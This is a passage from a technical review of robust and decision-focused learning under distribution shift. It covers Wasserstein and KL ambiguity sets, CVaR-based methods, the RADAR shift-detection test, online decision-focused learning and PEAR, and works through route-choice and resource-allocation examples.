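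In an ordinary year this choice loses the company 0.05 minutes a day. In the earlier snowy winter, when each kind of weather was equally common, it saves one minute a day. That winter has a KL divergence of 0.20 from the training year and lies far outside the set, but the robust choice still helps because the worst case in the set also had more snow. If the next year instead brings 80 percent rain, 15 percent dry days and 5 percent snow, which is also outside the set, the robust choice is the wrong one. The highway line then loses 0.80 minutes a day, while the other line loses only 0.20.

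### Which distributions belong in the set

KL divergence is one of the φ-divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The usual sets built on KL divergence can reweight outcomes that occurred in training but can't introduce new ones. If it never snowed in the training year, the set excludes every distribution in which it can snow, whatever the radius.

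The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, one must move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. If the set of allowed distributions has a radius of half a minute, an adversary could slow a road by half a minute every day, or by 5 minutes on a tenth of days. The set therefore includes distributions with travel times that nobody has recorded.

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set takes more work. The standard method, as *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it out, puts a price η on each unit of distance:

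worst-case loss = min over η ≥ 0 of [ηε + Σᵢ pᵢ · max over ξ of (loss(ξ) − η·distance(ξ, ξᵢ))].

For each training example ξᵢ, which has probability pᵢ, the inner maximization finds the data point ξ with the greatest loss after subtracting a penalty for its distance from ξᵢ. If the loss is linear in the data and the distance is a norm, this maximum has a closed form or a simple convex formulation. If ξ includes features that pass through a neural network and then a solver, finding the maximum requires a separate, difficult search for each training example. Wen and colleagues argue that the usual approximations make training too conservative.

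In their experiment, the Wasserstein-robust model beat the plain one on five of the seven test sets but did slightly worse on the two hardest. The KL-robust model beat the plain one on all seven, and it beat the Wasserstein-robust one on all but the unshifted data. The Wasserstein set can include new values, but this brought no visible benefit here.

### Searching with a diffusion model

3D-Learning, Wen and colleagues' own method, searches for bad distributions that still resemble real data. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps, 500 in this case. The ambiguity set contains the distribution generated by every diffusion model whose denoising loss on the training data is at most ε.

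The search starts from a diffusion model trained on the original sequences. It then fine-tunes the last ten denoising steps with reinforcement learning, rewarding samples on which the current predictor makes poor decisions. A penalty on the denoising loss grows when the loss exceeds the budget and shrinks when the loss falls below it. The tuned model generates a new dataset, the predictor trains on it, and the cycle repeats.

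Limiting the denoising loss also limits, up to constants, the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the weather example. The generated distribution must then give probability to everything in the training data, but it may also contain new values. This divergence alone can't keep the new values realistic, because replacing 3 percent of the training distribution with arbitrary data raises it by only about 0.03. Realism has to come from the diffusion model, which starts out trained on real data and changes only in its last steps.

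3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test set, but it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from protection against shift. Its regret was 60 percent below the plain model's on unshifted data and 54 percent below it on the hardest shift. A method that only gave more varied examples to a predictor with 751 training sequences might produce a similar pattern. When Wen and colleagues added noise to the hardest test set, 3D-Learning's regret averaged 46.8 percent of the plain model's, compared with 46.0 percent without noise, so the test adds little evidence that 3D-Learning is especially resistant to noise.

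The adversarial search seems to help, since fine-tuning the last 15 denoising steps gave an average regret of 15.5 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for the last five. A comparison with samples from the diffusion model before adversarial tuning would have separated the effect of the search more cleanly from the effect of training on generated data.

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case cost

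The adversary in 3D-Learning maximizes the cost of the decision, which it can sometimes do by making every option worse. If every route takes 10 minutes longer, the truck arrives 10 minutes later whatever the model predicts. Because this objective leaves out the best achievable cost, the search can move toward days when every route is slow.

Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, therefore maximize regret. Their first loss deals with errors in the measured costs, a problem that Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, also address. It places an uncertainty set U(c) around each measured cost vector c and takes

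max over c′ in U(c) of regret(ĉ, c′).

Their second loss deals with costs that change after training. It places a Wasserstein ambiguity set around the conditional empirical distribution P̂(·|x), an estimate from the data of how costs vary given the features x, and takes

max over Q in B(P̂(·|x), ε) of E_Q[regret(ĉ, c′)], with c′ drawn from Q.

This set covers cost shift. It doesn't make any combination of features more common, so it gives no direct protection against covariate shift.

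Suppose the measured times for the two routes are 30 and 35 minutes, and each may be off by 3. The first route's regret is at most 1 minute, if the true times are 33 and 32. The second route's regret is at most 11 minutes, if the true times are 27 and 38. The first route is still the better choice, but choosing the second now adds 10 minutes to the loss instead of 5.

More generally, with two routes whose measured times differ by g, the added loss is 2g if g is below 6 minutes and g + 6 otherwise. The robust loss never changes which route is better on a single day, but it gives relatively more weight to days when the routes are close. This matters when a misspecified model can't pick the better route every day.

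Both losses contain a maximum, which can be differentiated using Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, one finds the worst cost vector or distribution, holds it fixed, and takes the gradient of the loss there, with no extra term for how the worst case changes with the prediction. But regret in a linear program is still flat in places, so training needs a smoother loss, such as a surrogate, inside the maximum.

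Yamao and colleagues report that their method produces lower regret and more stable solutions than existing robust decision-focused methods. This supports their loss over other robust losses, but it doesn't show whether decision-focused training is more or less robust than training for accuracy.

### Preparing for the worst outcomes

One can also keep the training distribution fixed and focus on its worst outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR equals the mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches 0.

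CVaR is a worst case over the ambiguity set that contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely. In the weather example, the line that fails in snow has an average regret of 1.33 minutes over the worst 30 percent of days, the same as its average in the winter when snow was 3.33 times as common.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-DFL*, use CVaR to choose decisions. Their method replaces the single predicted cost vector with a generator that learns the whole distribution of costs for given features. For each decision, the generator draws a few hundred cost vectors, and the solver looks for the decision with the lowest average cost over the worst fraction α of them. The training loss is

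β · (CVaR of regret) + γ · (generative loss),

where the second term keeps the generator close to the data.

Calculating this regret requires the true cost distribution, which is unknown, so the method uses a second generator, trained beforehand on the same data and then frozen, as a stand-in. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the loss is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the stand-in and the true distribution, provided that costs don't change too steeply with the uncertain parameters. Their constant doesn't depend on α, but it must grow in proportion to 1/α. For example, if the stand-in misses a one-in-twenty chance of a 60-minute delay, the Wasserstein distance is only 3 minutes, but the average over the worst 5 percent of days is off by 60 minutes. The stand-in is therefore least reliable for the rare outcomes that the method is meant to handle.

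Another theorem puts an upper limit on the difference in regret between Gen-DFL and ordinary decision-focused learning. The limit grows with the variance of the costs and the bias of the ordinary predictor, and Wang and colleagues conclude that Gen-DFL's advantage is greatest when costs vary a lot. But an upper limit on an advantage doesn't prove that there is one, and this limit also grows when Gen-DFL's generator gets worse. The proof also assumes that the objectives are strongly convex in the decision, meaning that they curve upward by some minimum amount in every direction. Linear programs, such as the shortest-path problem, don't satisfy this assumption.

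The experiments are more favorable to Gen-DFL. In the most nonlinear of the simulated shortest-path problems, its regret was 13.4 percent of the optimal cost, against 81.8 percent for SPO+ and 45.8 percent for two-stage training. In the corresponding portfolio problem, regret was 3.6 percent for Gen-DFL, 7.0 percent for SPO+ and 16.2 percent for two-stage training. On knapsack problems, which ask which items to pack within a weight limit, Gen-DFL had no statistically significant advantage over either method. On a hospital-bed problem, several other methods did slightly better than Gen-DFL.

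These comparisons all use α = 1, so they measure average regret. With linear costs, this means only the mean of the sampled costs matters, so the large gain on shortest paths can't come from planning for bad outcomes, though the generator may have learned the mean better. The appendix also lists a different noise level and problem size for Gen-DFL than for its competitors on that task, which may be an error. In a separate portfolio test that examined bad outcomes, models trained with α = 0.5 beat models trained with α = 1, and the margin grew as the outcomes considered got worse. None of these tests used shifted data.

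The worst days for cost may also differ from the worst days for regret. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) compares a route that always takes 30 minutes with one that takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, the first route has the lower travel time (30 minutes against 40), but the second has the lower regret (10 against 25). A company that minimizes this measure of regret therefore chooses a route that is 6.5 minutes slower on average. Few dispatchers would want that, so deciding whether to limit cost or regret matters as much as the choice of method.

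Their own method, RESTRO, minimizes the CVaR of regret by giving more weight to training examples with high losses. It still makes a single prediction and uses an ordinary solver. They report substantially lower regret in the worst cases when the available decisions differ in how badly they can turn out. RESTRO reweights whole examples, features included, so in principle it also prepares the model for shifts that make high-loss examples more common. Gen-DFL applies CVaR to the costs for given features and does not protect against such shifts.

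### Putting robustness into the decision

Robust training has a limited effect if the solver then treats the prediction as certain. In a linear program, training can change which corner of the feasible region the solver returns, but it can't make the solver hedge by choosing a point between two corners.

In *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, Bitar (2024) studies decisions that minimize worst-case expected regret over a Wasserstein set. He shows that the worst-case expected regret equals the expected regret under the original distribution plus a term that pulls the decision toward the center of the feasible region as the set's radius grows. If costs can take any value, this term is the radius times the distance from the decision to the farthest feasible one, because that distance is the fastest rate at which regret can rise as costs change.

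Suppose a company can split its traffic between the 30-minute and the 35-minute route, with a share s on the slower one. The worst-case regret is then

5s + √2 · ε · max(s, 1 − s).

The best choice is to send all the traffic down the faster route if the radius is at most 3.54 minutes, and to split it equally if the radius is larger. This threshold is the distance from the costs (30, 35) to the nearest point where the routes tie, (32.5, 32.5), so the company starts to split the traffic once the set is large enough to reach a tie. With a single truck, both possible decisions have the same penalty, so the extra term doesn't affect the choice.

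Tan, Mao and colleagues argue in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* that robustness must be built into the decision stage, because decision-focused training can't remove the bias that a shift introduces. When two decisions have nearly equal predicted costs, a small bias can move the choice to a distant corner of the feasible region. They add a quadratic term in the decision w, (γ/2)‖w‖², to the objective, and show that this is equivalent to optimizing for the worst cost vector within some distance of the prediction. They also train the predictor through this robust problem, so that its predictions suit the decision rule that will use them.

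The rule lowers regret when predictions are bad but raises it when they are good. With γ = 10 and Model A's wrong forecast of 34 and 33 minutes, the rule sends 55 percent of the traffic to the slower route, for a regret of 2.75 minutes instead of 5. With a perfect forecast, it still sends 25 percent there, for a regret of 1.25 minutes instead of 0. In experiments on transport and portfolio problems, Tan and colleagues found the clearest benefits with few training samples, many decision variables and badly misspecified models.

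### How large should the set be?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss of a robustly trained model on the distribution it actually meets. For a Wasserstein set of radius r, the bound has the form

L · (distance from the new distribution to the nearest one in the set) + penalty(r) + a remainder,

where L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the data and the remainder doesn't depend on r. For ordinary training, the first term uses the full distance from the training distribution, and there is no penalty. If the distribution moves by 3 units, a radius of 2 reduces the first term from 3L to L. If it doesn't move at all, the company pays the penalty for nothing.

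The bound assumes that the loss changes gradually with the data. Regret changes gradually with the costs, but it can jump when a small change in a feature flips the decision, so the argument applies more easily to cost shift than to covariate shift. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't necessarily lower the loss.

Choosing a good radius requires some idea of how the data will shift. Li and colleagues favor a Wasserstein set when one knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction. If one knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, they find that robust satisficing can do better. This method sets an acceptable loss on familiar data and limits how quickly the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from that data. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

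Another option is to predict the center of the set instead of using the past data unchanged, as *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does. If the true distribution lies inside the set, which has radius ε, and is at most r from the predicted center, the excess cost of the robust decision is at most L(ε + r). A better forecast of the center permits a smaller radius and a tighter bound. The guarantee does not apply if the true distribution lies outside the set.

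For 3D-Learning, Wen and colleagues chose the budget ε = 0.03 because it gave the best average result over all their validation datasets. Smaller and larger budgets both gave higher regret. They tuned the competing methods similarly, which makes the comparison fairer. But the validation data probably included the shifted workloads. If so, the results show what robust training can achieve when it is tuned on examples of the coming shift. An operator facing an unknown shift has no such examples and may choose a worse budget.

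Training for the worst case also takes more computation. 3D-Learning took about 4,900 seconds to train, compared with 2,100 for the plain model, and used 6.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with under 35 megabytes. Once trained, the two predictors take equally long to run. Gen-DFL took about five times as long to train as ordinary decision-focused learning with 200 generated samples per decision, and up to twenty times as long with 800. After training, it still has to generate samples and solve a larger problem for every decision, which may rule it out where decisions must be fast.

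In the workload experiment, the masked copies reduced average regret over the seven test sets from 36 to 28 percent and needed almost no extra resources. KL-robust training reduced it to 26 percent but needed more than ten times the memory. An operator who lacks the resources for a diffusion model, or doesn't know what radius to choose, could reasonably start with masked copies.

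## Which shifts harm decisions, and how can a deployed model detect and follow them?

Before using a predictor, a company can search for the distribution on which the predictor performs worst, usually measured by accuracy. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) show in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* that a search based on accuracy can miss the shifts that harm decisions most.

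They study the allocation of scarce resources, such as treatments in an emergency room. Suppose patients arrive in pairs, and the hospital can give an intensive treatment to one patient in each pair. A model predicts each patient's probability of needing it. The model predicts 0.7 for patients with chest pain, who need the treatment, and 0.8 for patients with headaches, who don't. If a prediction above 0.5 counts as a yes, the model is right about chest pain and wrong about headaches.

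Accuracy is lowest when every patient has a headache. The model is wrong about all of them, but nobody needs the treatment, so the regret is zero. Regret is also zero when every patient has chest pain, because one patient in each pair goes without the treatment whatever the model predicts. The treatment goes to the wrong patient only when a pair contains one patient with chest pain and one with a headache. If a share p of patients have chest pain and patients arrive independently, 2p(1 − p) of pairs are mixed in this way. The worst shift for decisions is therefore an even mix, where accuracy is 50 percent and the treatment goes to the wrong patient in half the pairs.

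### Shifts within and between instances

The loss depends on which patients arrive on the same day, not only on the overall mix. If half of all days bring only chest pain and the other half only headaches, the overall mix is even, but the two kinds of patient never arrive together, so no pair goes wrong. Ren and colleagues therefore model the data at two levels. They first draw an instance of the allocation problem, such as a day with its own season and infection rates, and then draw individuals independently from that instance's distribution.

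A shift can change how common each instance is, how common each individual is within an instance, or both. A two-level ambiguity set limits each kind of change with a separate budget. Like the KL sets described earlier, it only reweights recorded cases.

The search first looks, in each instance separately, for the reweighting of individuals that maximizes the expected decision loss. It then gives more weight to the instances with the highest losses, and choosing these weights is a convex problem. The first step is harder because the expected loss can have many local maxima. The probability of drawing a particular group is a product with one factor per person, so the expected loss for a group of 40 is a polynomial of degree 40.

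Ren and colleagues make this step manageable by scaling the loss to be at most 1 and then subtracting 1. In the emergency room, let p and q be the shares of the two kinds of patient. The expected loss changes from 2pq to −p² − q², because a mixed pair now counts as 0 and any other pair as −1. The two expressions differ by 1 whenever p + q = 1, so the same mix maximizes both. But the second derivatives of the new expression are never positive, so raising one weight never increases the gain from raising another.

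Mathematicians call functions with this property DR-submodular, and the Frank–Wolfe method can maximize them approximately. It estimates from samples which individuals would raise the loss most, moves partway toward the allowed distribution that favors them, and repeats. The theory Ren and colleagues rely on guarantees at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the maximum.

They also compared the method with a standard polynomial solver on groups of eight people. The method came within 20 percent of the solver's value in 87 percent of the comparisons and within 40 percent in all of them. When the search falls short, it underestimates the worst case, and the true gap may be larger than these comparisons show because the solver can also stop at a lower, local maximum.

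### How far apart the worst cases are

The experiments used US census data, with each of the 50 states as an instance. The models predicted whether a person was employed, whether they earned more than $50,000, or how much they earned, and the decision was whom to help. For each state and task, Ren and colleagues trained one model for accuracy and one with a decision-focused SPO loss, 300 models in all.

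They then searched for the worst shift by several measures. Some scored individual predictions, such as the share of people misclassified, while others scored the decisions. In the simplest decision measure, top-k, the k people with the greatest predicted need get help, and the score is how many of them need it. In a knapsack version, helping people with more education costs more. A fairness measure compares how often people in need from different racial groups get help, and a utility measure gives more credit for money that goes to people with low incomes.

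When models for income classification were trained on cross-entropy, a standard accuracy loss, the worst shift for misclassification caused only 14 percent as much top-k loss as the worst shift for top-k. Testing these models only on the worst shift for accuracy would have underestimated the worst decision loss about sevenfold. The 14 percent comes from one task, but the worst shift for one measure was generally not the worst for another. Even the small change from top-k to its knapsack version could change which shift was worst.

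The measures differed because their worst shifts put more weight on different people. For cross-entropy, these were people about whom the model was confidently wrong. In one employment example, the worst shift for fairness put more weight on two groups with high predicted need: unemployed non-white people and white people with jobs. Unemployed non-white people then got help, while white people with jobs took places that unemployed white people needed. The model was right about the first group, so a search for inaccurate predictions would have given no reason to put more weight on it.

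A robustness test that reports only accuracy can therefore overstate harmless shifts and understate harmful ones. In the emergency room, accuracy would fall more on the day of headaches, which does no harm, than on the even mix, which is much more damaging. At a minimum, the test should also report the decision loss on each shift. But if the search selected shifts only for low accuracy, it may have missed the one that harms decisions most.

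The experiments don't show whether decision-focused models have a better worst case than accuracy-trained ones. Ren and colleagues divide each loss by the worst loss found for the same kind of model, so a fragile model and a robust one both have a worst case of 1.

### When is a decision no longer good enough?

After deployment, a company needs to notice harmful shifts without reacting to every change. With enough data, a test for any change in the data will detect harmless changes too. Tracking the outcome of the current decision can also mislead. Suppose a truck takes a 30-minute route instead of a 35-minute one. If both routes become 10 minutes slower, the trip takes longer, but the truck is still on the best route. If the second route instead speeds up to 25 minutes, the trip still takes 30 minutes, but the company should switch routes.

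*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test called RADAR, which monitors the gap between the expected cost of the current decision and the lowest expected cost possible under current conditions. This gap is 0 minutes in the first route example and 5 minutes in the second. RADAR raises an alarm when the data show that the gap exceeds a tolerance τ, which the company chooses.

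Measuring the gap requires knowing the planner's objective. A police department that draws patrol zones, for example, balances response times against officers' workloads. An outside analyst can see the map but not how much weight the department gave each aim. RADAR assumes the analyst knows the form of the objective but not these weights.

The test begins with inverse optimization, which finds the weights that make the existing decision as close to optimal as possible on the old data. Using these weights, the analyst computes the best decision for a random half of the new data. The other half then serves to compare the costs of the old and new decisions. With m observations in that half, the test statistic is

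√m · (average cost difference − τ) / (standard deviation of the differences).

At the 5 percent level, RADAR raises an alarm if this statistic exceeds 1.645. Suppose the old route takes an average of 5 minutes longer than the new one over 100 days, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the company tolerates a gap of 1 minute. The statistic is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2, so the company should reconsider the route.

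Splitting the data matters because the new decision was the best one for the half that produced it, partly by luck. Comparing costs on that same half would make the new decision look better than it is and lead to more false alarms. On the other half, a badly chosen new decision makes the cost gap look smaller on average, so the test may miss a problem but is less likely to raise a false alarm.

### What the alarm guarantees

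Zheng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the false-alarm rate doesn't exceed the chosen level when the true gap is within the tolerance. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by any fixed amount, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the samples grow. The proofs assume that costs change gradually with the decision and the weights, and that there is enough old data to make errors in the inferred weights small compared with the noise in the final comparison.

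The analyst must also be able to infer enough about the planner's weights from the old decision. Several sets of weights may explain that decision equally well but imply different gaps, some within the tolerance and some beyond it. More data from the new conditions can't show which set is right, because the uncertainty is about what the planner wants. The analyst can still limit false alarms by raising the tolerance by the largest possible difference between the gaps, but the test will then miss more real problems, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a decision is still good.

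For regular monitoring, RADAR repeats the test on a moving window of recent data. If the company plans N tests, each uses a level of α/N, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all N tests to about α or less. After a sudden harmful change that is large enough to detect, the alarm should come within roughly one window length plus the time between tests.

Mixing data from before and after a harmless change in one window can't by itself create a harmful gap. The lowest average cost on the mixed data is at least the weighted average of the lowest costs on the two parts, because one decision has to serve both. So if the gap was within the tolerance before and after the change, it is within the tolerance for the mixture too.

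### Clothing shelves and police zones

Zheng and colleagues compared RADAR with three other tests, which look for changes in the average of the data, anywhere in its distribution, or in the cost of the current decision. In one experiment, a shop divides its capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories, and pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset represent the items customers want. A harmless shift replaced some kinds of clothing with others but left each category's share of demand unchanged. A harmful shift changed the shares so that a different division of capacity became better, although the cost of the current one barely changed.

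The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 repetitions.

| Shift | RADAR | Change in average | Change in distribution | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, strength 0.6 | 4% | 90% | 100% | 12% |
| Harmless, strength 0.9 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful, strength 0.6 | 38% | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| Harmful, strength 0.9 | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR was the only test that detected the stronger harmful shift in most repetitions while rarely raising false alarms on the harmless ones. It still missed the harmful shift about a third of the time. The test for any change in distribution detected that shift almost as often as RADAR did, so RADAR's clearest advantage over it is a lower rate of false alarms.

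RADAR was also applied to the patrol plan that Atlanta's police department used from December 2011 to March 2019, which grouped 78 small areas into six zones. With a tolerance of 20 percent, RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, nearly three years before the department replaced the plan. A general test for change raised an alarm at every review.

Later evidence fits RADAR's warning. Another analysis found that workload variance between zones rose by about 18 percent in 2017, and the new plan reduced workload imbalance by 43 percent. But nobody knows exactly when the old plan became inadequate, so we can't tell whether June 2016 was the right time for an alarm. The date also depends on the tolerance.

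RADAR tests one fixed decision, such as a zone map, but a routing model makes a new decision each morning. A company could adapt the idea by retraining its model on half of the recent data and comparing the old and new models' decisions on the other half. Zheng and colleagues leave monitoring such decision rules to future work.

### Updating the model after every decision

A company can also keep updating its model without waiting for an alarm. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025), the company predicts the day's costs in each round, makes its decision, learns the true costs and updates the model's parameters θ for the next round. Both the distribution of features and their relation to costs may change between rounds.

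The company must learn the whole cost vector, including the costs of the options it didn't choose. A navigation service that tracks traffic on every road might have this information, but a company that records only its own trips would not.

The theory measures performance by cumulative regret, which covers many rounds rather than the single choice covered by decision regret. It compares the total cost with what other parameters of the same model would have achieved. Static regret uses the best single parameter setting for the whole period as the comparison. Dynamic regret allows a different setting in each round, but that setting must be chosen before the round's features are seen.

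Suppose the first route takes 30 minutes for six days and 40 minutes for the next four, while the second always takes 35. A company that always uses the first route spends 340 minutes. Always using the second route would have taken 350 minutes, so the static regret is zero. Switching to it after the sixth day would have taken 320 minutes, so the dynamic regret is 20 minutes. A company that expects lasting changes should therefore care more about dynamic regret.

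A model can have zero dynamic regret and still make some wrong decisions. In the earlier weather example, the best line had a mean decision regret of 0.4 minutes. If the mix of weather stays the same, that line's dynamic regret is zero because no other line does better.

### Why smoothing and randomness are needed

Because the gradient of the decision cost is zero or undefined, Capitaine and colleagues add a smoothing term to the optimization objective during training. For a general feasible region, this term is a logarithmic penalty that keeps the solution away from the boundary.

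When the task is to choose one option, an entropy term spreads the choice over all the options. If the predicted times for two routes are 34 and 33 minutes and the term has a weight of 1, the slower route gets a share of 27 percent. With a weight of 0.1, its share is less than 0.01 percent, which is closer to the real decision but leaves almost no gradient. Actual decisions still come from the ordinary solver.

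Even the smoothed cost isn't generally convex in the parameters, so gradient descent may get stuck. Both proposed algorithms therefore use an approximate oracle, a procedure that finds parameters whose training cost is within ξ of the lowest possible. They also use randomness in different ways.

DF-FTPL (Decision-Focused Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader) adds a random linear term to the total smoothed cost over all past rounds, then searches for the parameters that minimize the sum. Without the random term, two settings with nearly equal totals could alternate in having the lower total, and the algorithm could switch to the wrong one every round. The random term makes the choice less sensitive to a single round's result.

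DF-OGD, short for Decision-Focused Online Gradient Descent, uses only the latest round. The oracle finds parameters ϑ that would have worked well in that round. The algorithm then picks a random point u on the line segment between the current parameters θ and ϑ, computes the gradient there, and takes a step from θ. This works without convexity because, for the smoothed cost f,

f(θ) − f(ϑ) = (average of ∇f(u) along the segment) · (θ − ϑ).

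The gradient at a random point on the segment therefore gives, on average, the information needed to compare θ with ϑ.

### How fast the regret shrinks

For DF-FTPL, Capitaine and colleagues prove that the average static regret per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, plus the oracle's error ξ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the first part takes 16 times as many rounds. For DF-OGD, the corresponding bound on average dynamic regret is proportional to

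((1 + P) / T)^(1/4), plus ξ,

where P is the total distance between the parameters that the oracle finds in successive rounds. If these parameters move slowly enough, the first part of the bound shrinks toward zero. If they move by a similar amount in every round, P grows as fast as T, and the bound never shrinks. This can happen even when the underlying conditions are stable, because each set of parameters fits only one day's data.

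The bounds assume that costs are bounded, that the set of allowed parameters is bounded and convex, and that near-ties are rare. The last condition resembles the one Hu and colleagues used, but it concerns predicted costs and must hold for every allowed θ. It excludes a linear model with all its parameters at zero, which predicts a tie every day. To show that the condition is reasonable, Capitaine and colleagues give an example that keeps the parameters on the surface of a sphere. That surface isn't convex, so the example doesn't meet all the assumptions, though a convex set that stays away from zero could.

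The oracle is another strong assumption. In practice, it is replaced by stochastic gradient descent, which may stop at a poor local minimum, so ξ may not be small.

### Comparison with online two-stage training and SPO

In the main experiment, a linear model had to choose the cheapest of five items in each of 5,000 rounds, and the true costs were highly nonlinear functions of the features. Averaged over 10 runs, both decision-focused algorithms had lower costs than an online two-stage model and an online version of SPO, but their predictions had larger squared errors. The decision-focused algorithms also had lower costs in a test with 80 items.

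These results don't show that the algorithms can follow a lasting shift, because the true relation between features and costs only varied randomly around a fixed average from round to round. DF-OGD's oracle also took 10 gradient steps per round before the main update, while the two-stage model took only one step, so some of DF-OGD's advantage may come from the extra training.

The comparison with SPO has a more serious problem, which is that the loss printed in the paper's appendix isn't the SPO+ loss. Its gradient with respect to the predictions doesn't depend on the true costs, so training on it would raise the predicted cost of whichever item the model chose, even if that item was the cheapest. The formula may be only a misprint, but if the code uses it too, we can learn little about SPO+ from the result.

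Another experiment varied how far the true costs departed from a linear function. Decision-focused updating became competitive with two-stage updating as the linear model became more misspecified, which agrees with the theory for data that don't shift.

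## What happens when the constraints or the objective change?

A closed road, a new rule or a smaller budget changes the optimization problem but not the relation between features and costs. Accurate predictions still limit regret after such a change, but predictions that were only good for making decisions on the old problem may lead to bad decisions on the new one. Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing squared-error training with several decision-focused methods on three problems.

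The researchers who compared these methods developed one of them, PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient). They also chose the settings for the other methods, so PEAR's lead calls for some caution. Their finding that squared error sometimes does best is more convincing because it doesn't favor their own method.

### How PEAR filters the prediction error

PEAR trains on the projected error described earlier. For each training example, it solves the problem with the predicted costs, finds the constraints that bind, and collects their coefficients in a matrix J. With e = ĉ − c as the prediction error and H as the matrix of the objective's curvature, the gradient is

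g = H⁻¹e − H⁻¹Jᵀv, where v solves (JH⁻¹Jᵀ)v = JH⁻¹e.

The term H⁻¹e gives more weight to errors in directions where the objective is flat, because an error moves the decision further there. The other term filters out errors that can't affect the decision. Since v has only one entry per binding constraint, the system is small, and PEAR doesn't have to differentiate through the solver's steps.

For linear programs, Lee and colleagues add the quadratic term described earlier and put back some of the error that the filter removed, scaled to a tenth of the length of g. In the earlier two-route example, the filter kept (+3, −3) of Model A's error and removed (+1, +1). Putting some of the removed part back gives a gradient of (+3.3, −2.7), up to a scale factor. Training with this gradient still widens the predicted gap between the routes, but it also lowers the average prediction, which was a minute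 too high. PEAR, as tested on linear programs, therefore trains partly for accuracy.

### A new trip, a smaller knapsack and short-selling

In the path and knapsack problems, the true costs or values were degree-eight polynomials of the features, and every method trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The training trip crossed a five-by-five grid from the top left to the bottom right, on roads leading right or down. The test trip ran from the bottom left to the top right, according to the appendix, although Lee and colleagues describe the change as swapping the origin and destination. Only the vertical roads changed direction.

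The knapsack problem had 100 items, and its capacity fell from 50 to 30 percent of the items' total weight. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible total, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Original trip | New trip | Capacity 50% | Capacity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.29 | 4.25 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.76 | 1.98 |
| PFYL | 5.2 | 32.3 | 1.06 | 2.66 |
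| DBB | 14.8 | 31.1 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.35 | 7.20 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.44 | 1.63 |

PFYL adds random noise to the predicted costs, DBB deliberately changes them and measures how the decision changes, and LAVA compares the best decision with neighboring corners of the feasible region.

Squared error had the highest regret on the original trip but the lowest on the new one. Its regret hardly changed, which suggests that the new trip is no harder in itself. Misspecification doesn't explain the reversal either, because the reversal also occurred when the true costs were only quadratic and a linear model could almost match them. In that case, squared error had a regret of 0.14 percent on both trips, while the regret of SPO+ rose from 0.12 to 9.4 percent and that of PEAR from 0.10 to 0.32 percent.

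PEAR had the lowest regret of the decision-focused methods after each change. Lee and colleagues conclude that it also degraded least, but DBB's regret rose slightly less on both problems in the table, by 16.2 points against PEAR's 17.2 on the path and by 1.08 against 1.19 on the knapsack. PEAR's regret on the new trip was five times its original level, while DBB's doubled from a much higher start. A company would still prefer PEAR to DBB on both trips, though PEAR's result on the new trip varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

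The third problem used returns of large US stocks from 2010 to 2024. The models were trained for portfolios that could only hold stocks, but the test also allowed short-selling (betting that a stock will fall) up to a limit per stock. The competing methods, QPTH and CvxpyLayers, differentiate through the solver.

| Training method | No short-selling | Limit of 10% per stock | Limit of 100% per stock |
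|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 90.8 | 119.9 | 138.3 |
| QPTH | 87.9 | 129.3 | 162.4 |
| CvxpyLayers | 87.4 | 129.8 | 167.6 |
| PEAR | 85.4 | 124.1 | 153.4 |

The model trained on squared error again went from last place to first. It had originally trailed by at most about 5 points, less than the standard deviation of roughly 7 points between runs of each decision-focused method. As the short-selling limit rose, its lead over PEAR grew from 4 points to 15. None of the models did well in absolute terms, because their regret exceeded 100 percent, which means they lost more than the best portfolio's entire objective value.

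### Did the other methods memorize routes?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the other decision-focused methods memorized optimal paths instead of learning costs that carry over to a new trip. Memorization in the usual sense is unlikely, because the models had low regret on 500 unseen test examples of the original trip, and a linear model with five features has too few parameters to store 1,000 separate routes. The models had learned something general about the original trip, but the new trip required different information.

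For example, suppose the roads around a single block take 4 minutes (top), 7 (bottom), 5 (left) and 6 (right). A truck going from the top left corner to the bottom right can take the top and right roads (10 minutes) or the left and bottom roads (12 minutes). Suppose a model predicts 9 minutes for the top, 2 for the bottom, 10 for the left and 1 for the right. All four predictions are wrong, but they add up to the correct total for each route.

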